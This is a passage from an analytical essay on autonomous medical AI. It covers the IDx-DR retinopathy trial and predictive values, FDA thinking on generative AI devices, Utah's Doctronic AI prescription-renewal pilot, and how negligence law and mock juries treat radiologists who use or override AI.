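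The distinction matters because the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity, 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, was well above 75 per cent but included values slightly below 85. The interval for specificity, 88.3 to 92.7 per cent, was above both figures. Forty patients had no usable expert reading. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent, which is below 85 per cent but still high enough to pass the formal test.

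Ophthalmologists seem to do worse, though the comparison is indirect. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly found 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases, judged by the same scale of disease. No ophthalmologist examined the trial's patients for the study, and two of the earlier studies date from 1993 and 2004. The paper also does not give the specialists' specificity, which matters because a doctor who flags fewer people will miss more cases but raise fewer false alarms.

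Without the IDx-DR test, many patients would have no eye examination. Suppose 100 people have the disease and half of them see an eye specialist, who finds 73 per cent of cases. The specialist would find about 37 people with the disease. If all 100 took the IDx-DR test during an ordinary appointment, it would flag 87. Those patients would still have to see a specialist for treatment, and if only half of them went, about 44 would be seen. Much of the test's advantage therefore depends on how many of the patients it flags go on to see a specialist.

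The FDA justified letting IDx-DR diagnose without a doctor's check largely on the grounds that a single error is likely to do little harm. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test may find a missed case, and patients should be seeing an eye specialist anyway. A false positive leads to an examination that guidelines already recommend once a year. The errors were also concentrated in the less urgent cases. IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was under threat, based on the experts' reading of the photographs.

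Repeating the test straight away would add little protection. In a separate study of 24 people, each photographed ten times, the system gave 23 of them the same answer every time. If it misses a case today, it will probably miss it again tomorrow. Testing again next year helps if the disease has become easier to see.

The authorisation is also narrow, covering only people aged 22 or over who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only one model of camera. The label warns that the system does not check for glaucoma or any other disease. These conditions of sale are an example of the functional specificity that Lee and See describe.

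### One device, different clinics

Sensitivity and specificity do not tell a doctor how likely a particular result is to be right. That also depends on how common the disease is among the people who take the test. The chance that a positive result is right, known as the positive predictive value, is

**(sensitivity × disease rate) ÷ [sensitivity × disease rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate)]**

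Abràmoff and colleagues give the trial's disease rate as 23.8 per cent. Among 1,000 such patients, IDx-DR flags 208 of the 238 who have the disease and 71 of the 762 who do not. So 208 of 279 positive results are right, or about 75 per cent. In a clinic where 5 per cent of patients have the disease, the system would flag 44 of every 1,000 patients correctly and 88 wrongly, so only 33 per cent of positive results would be right.

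| Disease rate | Correct positives per 1,000 patients | False positives | Missed cases | Share of positives that are right | Share of negatives that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent | 44 | 88 | 6 | 33 per cent | 99.3 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 87 | 84 | 13 | 51 per cent | 98.5 per cent |
| 23.8 per cent | 208 | 71 | 30 | 75 per cent | 95.8 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 349 | 56 | 51 | 86 per cent | 91.4 per cent |

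Doctors should therefore trust a positive result more, and a negative result less, where the disease is more common. A doctor at the clinic with a 5 per cent disease rate should tell a patient with a positive result that they probably don't have the disease but need to see a specialist to be sure. A doctor at the clinic with a 40 per cent rate should worry more about the patients the system clears, because about one in 12 of them has the disease.

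Negative results are also where the system actually works alone. A specialist examines the patients it flags, if they turn up, but nobody routinely reviews the images of those it clears.

The trial's disease rate, 23.8 per cent, is higher than an ordinary clinic might see because the trial included extra high-risk patients. Without them, 97 of 500 patients had the disease, or 19.4 per cent, and about 69 per cent of positive results would be right. Repeat testing also changes the rate. At the trial's rate, only about 4 per cent of patients who test negative have the disease. Some of the others will develop it over the following year, but if these patients return for another test, the rate among them will probably be well below 23.8 per cent, and a larger share of positive results will be false.

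These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, which is only roughly true. A clinic with fewer cases may also have milder ones, which are harder to detect. The FDA requires developers to report predictive values, but the values from one trial apply only to clinics with a similar disease rate. The authorisation is the same for every clinic, so each has to work out how far to trust a result.

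### Autonomous diagnosis since 2018

IDx-DR's authorisation created a new class of device, which made approval easier for later products. A developer can now get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already in the class. AEYE-DS was cleared this way in November 2022, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Fierce Biotech's *IHealthScreen nabs FDA nod for AI-backed dx to spot mild diabetic retinopathy* reports that the maker of the more recent iPredict-DR says any minimally skilled health worker can use it. The rules for the class require developers to measure sensitivity and specificity, train operators and test how well the training works, but they set no minimum scores. The 85 and 82.5 per cent thresholds applied only to one trial.

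Some newer systems give results to patients as well as clinicians. In April 2026, TytoCare (2026) announced authorisation for software that detects a bulging eardrum, a common sign of ear infection, in videos from its digital otoscope. The software informs the patient and supports the clinician's diagnosis, so it is less autonomous than IDx-DR.

Few devices have evidence as good as the IDx-DR trial. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from enrolment. Only three had evidence on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Even the IDx-DR trial measured whether the system found the disease, not whether fewer people went blind. FDA authorisation is therefore a poor guide to how much a device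 improves patients' health.

### Generative AI and chatbots

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to test because it can give many different answers. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. This appears to conflict with UpDoc's (2026) announcement in June that the FDA had cleared its software, which the company describes as the first medical device to use large language models that interact with patients. The software can, for example, adjust a patient's insulin within limits that a doctor has approved. The clearance may cover a narrower function than the language model itself, but neither statement makes this clear.

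In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. The paper sorts uses of generative AI by how far the software directs or takes action and by how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Supplying information is at the low end of the first scale, and functions that act alone, such as prescribing drugs, are at the high end. Utah is already trying autonomous prescribing for renewals. EASA similarly uses separate scales for authority and severity, but in more detail. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not say how much evidence each combination would need, or which software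 would count as a device.

Nobody can test every question a user might ask, so the FDA suggests assessing these systems somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The first is benchmark testing of clinical knowledge, safety and communication. The second is confirmation in realistic conditions, which could mean anything from a study of old patient records to a randomised trial.

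The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It is already piloting something similar, called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data without the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. This approach puts more of the risk on the first patients, and it works only if someone notices the errors. With a system like IDx-DR, a missed case might go unnoticed for years.

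MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's oversight, even though the January guidance treats software that makes medical recommendations to patients as a device. This is probably because device status depends on what a company intends its product for, and companies offer general chatbots for almost everything. People still use them for health, and at a 2025 FDA advisory meeting a researcher cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health.

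The result is hard to justify under the checking rule. A doctor who uses exempt software should have the training, sources and time to check its advice, while a patient who asks a chatbot may have none of these. If patients catch fewer errors, they need a more accurate system, or one used only where mistakes do little harm. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA acknowledges part of this problem in its discussion paper, recognising that some users cannot spot wrong outputs and may be harmed by relying on them. The agency also asks whether telling patients to "talk to your doctor" makes a tool's advice any less directive.

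Comments on the paper closed on 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington warns that this could take months or years, since the key guidance on earlier kinds of AI device came years after the agency's first discussion paper in 2019.

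## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, an AI system made by the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for people in Utah, a job that state law reserves for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft", sets the terms. It relaxes oversight in stages, with doctors checking every renewal at first and later only a sample.

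The agreement suspends only state rules. According to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives see the system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

### The three phases

A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and blood tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor's review.

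| Phase | Renewals covered | Doctors' check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals, once a month |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that the figure of 250 applied to each class of drug, but the signed agreement has a single total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office has since changed the rule so that each medication group needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can leave phase 1. The agreement lists nine classes of drug, such as cardiovascular and metabolic. If these are the groups, doctors must review 2,250 renewals before the whole list can leave phase 1.

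The signed agreement lists things to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for any of them. The office has been stricter with newer pilots in which AI starts a treatment. These need at least 95 per cent agreement with doctors, and the AI must never have missed a condition that should have stopped it.

### Drugs and liability

The original list had 192 drugs. It left out controlled substances, and Doctronic removed all injectable drugs. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot excluded higher-risk drugs and those that need regular laboratory tests, but the list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose depends on blood tests. It also included flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous rhythms, and a headache remedy containing the sedative butalbital.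 The office has since removed both.

The AI asks patients whether they have had the right tests. But researchers quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) point out that public documents do not show that the AI can see the results or a doctor's notes. A patient may remember having a blood test without knowing that the result meant the dose should be lowered.

Doctronic is responsible for how the system operates, and patients keep their right to sue. The company must also cover claims against the two state agencies that signed the agreement. Each renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, but the licensing division has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being named on renewals for patients they had no contact with. But the office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched".

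Patients may find it hard to use their right to sue. The researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and required individual arbitration. The office now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to insure or self-insure against it.

### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 per cent. They considered 31 per cent of the referrals overcautious. For every 100 requests, this works out as follows:

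| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6 |
| Refer to a doctor (28) | 19 | 9 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which calls the sample small. The percentages were published without the number of cases. Nonalgorithmic, citing later data published by the Utah radio station KUER, reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter, compared with the earlier figure of 72 per cent, which may leave out people who gave up, failed an identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list.

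Doctronic prefers to cite 97 per cent agreement, which is the share of renewals that at least one of two doctors found appropriate. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the score. If a second doctor had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 9 per cent of them, at least one doctor would have objected to about 17 per cent of all the recommended renewals.

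### Agreement and correctness

Even full agreement between the doctors and the AI would not show that the renewals were right. The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the doctor and the AI could make the same mistake. The doctors were also reviewing a decision the AI had already made, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, and they worked for the company whose product they were judging. In the IDx-DR trial, by contrast, outside experts supplied the reference diagnoses and a contractor prevented the company from accessing the results.

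Agreement is also likely when most requests are routine. If "overcautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, the doctors favoured renewal in about 74 of every 100 cases (the 66 they approved and the nine they thought the AI should not have referred). A program that approved everything would have agreed with them 74 per cent of the time. Doctronic's system agreed with them in 85 per cent of cases, which is better, but by less than one would expect from the headline figures.

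The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is some evidence that the AI's decisions are within the normal range of medical practice, but it does not show whether patients did well on the drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page records no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, but harm from a bad renewal might be mistaken for a worsening of the patient's illness. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits at that point.

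The state has begun an independent review by ten volunteer clinicians but had published no overall findings by late November. Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI, though it is unclear whether the volunteers or Doctronic's doctors identified them. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals, so if all 13 were among them, they make up at least 2.2 per cent of the total.

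### What 250 clean reviews would prove

The calculation for failure-free flying hours also works for reviews. If doctors check 250 renewals and find no errors, the state can be 95 per cent confident that the AI's error rate, p, is below about 1.2 per cent, or one in 84:

**(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2 per cent**

This assumes the doctors catch every error. The limit rises to 1.5 per cent if they catch 80 per cent of errors, and to 3 per cent if they catch 40 per cent.

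In the actual reviews, doctors did not approve every renewal. If two doctors decline to approve 3 per cent of renewals, a batch of 250 will contain seven or eight that they declined. If seven of those are real errors, the state can be confident only that the error rate is below about 5 per cent.

Whether 1.2 per cent is good enough depends on the drug. Under the checking rule, a doctor's review is worth dropping when it costs more than the harm it prevents on average. A run of n clean reviews shows that the rate of errors a doctor would catch is below about 3 ÷ n. If a wrong renewal does harm L and a review costs c, the number needed to justify dropping the review is therefore

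**n ≈ 3 × L ÷ c**

The share of errors that doctors catch doesn't matter if the reviews in the trial are as good as the ones they would replace. So 250 clean reviews are enough only if the average harm from a wrong renewal is less than about 84 times the cost of a review.

If a review costs $10, that limit is $840. A wrong renewal of the hay fever drug loratadine probably does less harm than that, so 250 reviews may be more than loratadine needs. If one in ten wrong renewals of apixaban led to a bleed or a stroke costing $100,000, the average harm from a wrong renewal would be $10,000, and the state would need about 3,000 clean reviews. At the pace of the first nine months, the AI would take more than three and a half years to complete that many renewals, even if all of them were for apixaban.

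The original rule suited this range of drugs poorly, since 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one per drug. Counting by group is better, but the drug list's classes are based on medical use rather than danger. One class contains aspirin as well as apixaban and rivaroxaban. If only 20 of its 250 clean reviews were for rivaroxaban, that drug's error rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that a later pilot, August AI's refill programme, does have a drug list ranked by risk.

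Another 1,000 clean reviews in phase 2 would lower the overall limit to 0.24 per cent. However, doctors do these reviews after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. A doctor who finds a wrong thyroid dose a few days later can still prevent most of the harm, but may be too late to stop a dangerous drug interaction.

In phase 3, doctors never see at least 90 per cent of renewals, so the sampling mainly helps to detect whether the system is getting worse. With 1,000 renewals a month, a 5 per cent sample has 50 cases. If the error rate rose to 3 per cent, a month's sample would have a 22 per cent chance of containing no errors. A 10 per cent sample would cut that chance to 5 per cent.

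Changes to the software weaken the evidence further. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after the findings on overcaution. This might save patients some unnecessary referrals, but it could also approve more bad renewals. Strictly speaking, the count of clean reviews would also have to restart, as with aircraft software.

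### The medical board's objections

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may spend months or years on outdated treatment. The American College of Physicians made a similar point in a letter to the board's chair, saying that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

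The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. Its main argument was that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor still approved every renewal.

That was a good reason not to stop phase 1, but it did not answer the objection to phases 2 and 3, when the AI would send renewals without waiting for a doctor. The board did not discuss patients who go without their drugs because they cannot get a renewal in time. Without the AI, these patients may get no treatment rather than a careful reassessment. So far the trial has produced little evidence on how many such patients there are or how much the AI helps them.

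The state has since set up a working group with the board. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne creams and gels, met the board before its pilot was approved, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

### Late 2026

Doctronic was still in phase 1 about seven months after the launch. The AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so at most two medication groups could have reached 250. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running on 1 December, which suggests the office has extended it.

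On 24 November, the office published a draft law on clinical AI for the legislature's 2027 session. It defines "meaningful review" as a licensed professional evaluating the specific output for each patient before the patient receives it, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards does not count, so only phase 1 of Doctronic's agreement could qualify. Even phase 1 might not, because the draft also excludes review by clinicians who have too little time or information to judge the case. AI that works without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and patients could sue whoever controls it for malpractice, as they can sue a doctor.

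## Radiologists, AI and the legal standard of care

Malpractice law is part of the law of negligence, so a patient who sues must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused the injury by doing so. If the doctor used AI, the court has to decide how far a competent doctor would have relied on it. Courts decide this only after a patient has been harmed, so the doctor doesn't have the answer in advance, and a ruling about one tool may be of little help with the next.

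Radiology is likely to produce many of the early legal cases. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) points out that radiologists already use AI extensively and that missing an abnormality can be fatal. Years later, a lawyer can also show a jury the scan and the AI's mark on the spot that the radiologist dismissed.

### Professional custom and its limits

English courts start from a 1957 case, Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that under the Bolam test, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. A 1998 case, Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. A radiologist who overrode an AI's warning could therefore defend the decision by finding respected colleagues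 who would have done the same, provided their reasons made sense.

*KJY v University College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* shows how a dispute over an X-ray report reaches an English court. In October 2010 two doctors reviewed abdominal X-rays of a newborn boy and reported nothing wrong with his hips. Fourteen months later a surgeon diagnosed a hip that had not developed properly. The parties disagreed about whether the doctors had been negligent, so each instructed its own expert radiologist. If an AI had flagged the hip, the experts would also have had to say how a competent radiologist would respond.

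American courts traditionally judged doctors by the custom of their profession, which gave them more protection than most defendants had. The best-known case on the limits of custom is The T.J. Hooper (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the owners of these tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

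In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand put the idea as a formula. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the chance of an accident without it and L the resulting loss, leaving out the precaution is negligent when

**B < P × L**

This formula is nearly the same as the checking rule given earlier, with B as the cost of a check, except that the checking rule also allows for checks that miss errors. Juries do not normally work through either formula, but both explain why a cheap and effective AI could become part of the standard of care before most doctors use it.

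The law now gives doctors less special treatment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in both the United States and Germany from judging doctors by customary practice to judging them by what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available. Under the newer standard, radiologists who did not use AI have a weaker defence if they argue that none of their colleagues used it either.

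### The UK taskforce on using AI and not using it

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the fullest account of how English law might treat AI, its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce. The statement is guidance and does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* notes that English judges have directly adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

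The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that the existing law of negligence can deal with AI. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a court would hear expert evidence on what a reasonable member of the profession would have done for the same task in the same situation, and would consider any regulator's guidance. Professionals risk liability if they use a tool without investigating it first, do not understand it well enough, or fail to oversee its output. The same principles apply to lawyers.

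Failing to use AI can also be negligent. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports the taskforce's example of a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at identifying cancerous tumours and was available at a reasonable cost. Both conditions matter, and they correspond to the two sides of Hand's formula. The standard of care also rises as tools improve and spread. No one will announce when reading scans without AI becomes negligent, so a radiologist may first learn of this from a court judgment about a scan read years earlier.

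A duty to use AI does not require a radiologist to accept its findings. A radiologist who runs the software, looks again at the area it flags and records a sound reason for disagreeing has used the tool, and meets the Bolam standard if a responsible body of colleagues would also have disagreed. Clyde & Co similarly advise clinicians who use chatbots to record why they used one, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer.

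A doctor who reasonably relies on AI that turns out to be wrong is probably not negligent, so the patient has to seek compensation from someone else. A National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust cannot pass its duty to patients on to the supplier, and Mishcon de Reya reads the final statement as making a trust liable even if it was not careless in allowing the AI. The developer may also owe a duty. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, says the taskforce would consider such a duty where the developer knew, or should have known, that the AI's scan-reading errors were likely, harmful and difficult for radiologists to detect. In terms of the checking rule, the case for making the developer pay is stronger when radiologists can catch fewer of the errors.

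Suing over a defective product is harder because the English statute on product liability does not clearly cover software sold by itself. A scanner with built-in AI might count as a product, but a chatbot probably would not.

Some claims that a radiologist should have used AI could fail because the patient cannot prove causation. The patient has to show what would probably have happened with proper care, and therefore what the AI would have found. An expert could run the software on the old scan, and the taskforce expects such experiments to fill some gaps in the evidence. But they are convincing only if the expert can obtain the version that was on sale at the time, and the patient must still show that the radiologist would have acted on the result.

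### How mock jurors judged missed diagnoses

Few courts have decided cases like these, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They recruited 1,334 English-speaking adults in the United States. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer, and the patient died. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, participants answered only one yes-or-no question: whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

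The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The results for the brain bleed come from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the plaintiff |
| --- | --- |
| No mention of AI | About 56 per cent |
| The AI also found no bleed | 50 per cent |
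| The AI also found no bleed, and its error rate | About 33 per cent |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9 per cent |
| The AI flagged the bleed, and its error rate | Below 72.9 per cent |

The radiologist made the same mistake in all five versions. The share of participants siding with the plaintiff was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had flagged the bleed than when participants read nothing about AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7 per cent sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, more than when the AI had also missed it.

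An AI that misses the same bleed may help the radiologist's defence a little. The share siding with the plaintiff was 50 per cent in that case and 56 per cent without AI, though the difference could be chance. Taking the figures at face value, the average missed bleed becomes harder to defend once the AI has flagged more than about a quarter of those the radiologist misses. If it has flagged half of them, the average share siding with the plaintiff is about 61 per cent, roughly a tenth higher than without AI. Using AI could still reduce the radiologist's total legal risk if heeding its correct flags prevented at least one miss in eleven.

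Bernstein explains the effect of error rates by saying that people tend to assume AI gets everything right until told otherwise. This fits the cases where the AI flagged the bleed, but it fits less well when the AI missed it too. Learning that an AI makes mistakes should make its agreement with the radiologist a weaker defence, yet participants became more lenient. Perhaps seeing the error rate reminded them that every reader of scans misses some abnormalities.

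Most of an AI's flags can be false even when it detects most bleeds, which jurors may not expect. Suppose an AI detects 90 per cent of brain bleeds and wrongly flags 10 per cent of scans without one, and 2 per cent of scans show a bleed. By the formula for positive predictive value given earlier, about 84 of every 100 flags would be false. A radiologist doing the job properly would therefore dismiss most of this AI's flags, but a jury sees only the dismissed flag that turned out to be correct.

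### Reading the scan twice

The same group then tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, describes an experiment with 282 participants. In the experiment's scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Doctors give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

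Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of these 142 people (74.7 per cent) sided with the plaintiff. The other 140 read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan first without the AI and then again with it, and 74 of them (52.9 per cent) sided with the plaintiff. The difference of 22 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 33, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. The share siding with the plaintiff after two readings was close to the 56 per cent in the first experiment when the radiologist did not use AI.

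The experiment does not separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. Forming an opinion first has some support from the research on appropriate reliance, in which people tended to use advice better after committing to their own answer. A double reading could therefore protect patients as well as doctors. But it takes time, and a hurried first look, recorded mainly in case of a lawsuit, would do little for either. If double reading became normal practice, a radiologist who read only once might have to justify that decision.

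### The incentive to defer

Radiologists can avoid the penalty for disagreeing with AI by deferring to it. According to Bettelheim, Bernstein fears that this will lead to defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves from lawsuits. The extra tests raise costs and worry patients.

Suppose an AI flags a possible bleed that the radiologist is confident is a false alarm, and such flags turn out to be real once in 2,000 times. Suppose also that a repeat scan costs the patient's insurer $500, and that catching a real bleed in time prevents $500,000 worth of harm on average. The expected benefit of the scan is then $250, which is less than its cost, so the radiologist should not order it.

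The radiologist faces different costs. Suppose one in five patients with a missed bleed sues, and losing would cost the radiologist $200,000 in premiums, lost work and reputation. The expected cost of skipping the scan is then $20 multiplied by the chance of losing the case. If we estimate that chance from the mock jurors' votes, the expected cost is $11.20 without AI and $14.60 if the radiologist has overridden a flag. If ordering the scan takes a few minutes of the radiologist's time, worth $12, the flag changes the decision from skipping the scan to ordering it. The radiologist then orders a scan that costs twice what it is worth, even if they don't believe the AI.

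The radiologist has reason to order too many checks because others bear most of the burden of each one. This is the opposite of the earlier case, in which an employee had reason to check too little because he or she bore only part of the loss from an error.

Radiologists may well act on AI flags they doubt. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists about a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain, only two agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. Twelve thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 agreed that the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. The survey did not record what the radiologists did after a flag. If liability leads them to act on flags anyway, they will rely heavily on the AI while trusting it little, and teaching them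 how far to trust it won't change much.

Deferring to AI can also harm patients directly. Doctors withhold t-PA when they suspect bleeding, and the drug works only in the first hours after a stroke. A radiologist who accepts a false flag for bleeding to be safe could deprive a stroke patient of the chance to recover. That patient might sue too. Bernstein's experiments show the legal risk of overriding a correct flag, but they don't measure the risk of accepting a false one because they covered only radiologists who missed something.

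For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited 2,000 Americans in 2020 to judge a doctor who treats ovarian cancer with advice from an AI. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and doctors. The AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is always harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

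| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Doctors who rejected standard advice, going against both the AI and normal practice, got the lowest average rating in all three groups. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it earned statistically equivalent ratings. Doctors therefore have the strongest incentive to follow the AI when it recommends standard care, and they appear to risk little by rejecting its unusual advice when they have good reason to. Tacconelli and colleagues reasonably conclude that malpractice law need not stand in the way of medical AI. But judging by the same ratings, malpractice law could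 also discourage doctors from departing from standard treatment for an unusual patient.

### How far mock juries predict real courts

These experiments are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how often doctors would lose, on which the two sets of studies disagree. Most of Bernstein's participants found against the radiologist even without AI, while the average ratings in the chemotherapy study were all above the midpoint of 4, in the doctor's favor. The studies used different cases and questions, and the answers evidently depend heavily on both. In actual American malpractice trials, doctors win most verdicts.

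Jurors in a real trial also hear experts for each side explain the scan and lawyers question them. The judge instructs the jurors on the law, and they argue with one another before deciding. Bernstein's participants read a short description and answered one question on their own. A competent defence lawyer would try to put the AI's error rate before the jury, so the versions with error rates are probably closer to a real trial than the version that produced the 72.9 per cent figure.

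However, the experiments test only what happens at trial, and most claims end long before that. A recorded flag might lead a patient's lawyer to take a case they would otherwise have refused, or lead an insurer to settle. Mock-jury experiments cannot detect these effects, which could matter more to doctors than a change in verdicts.

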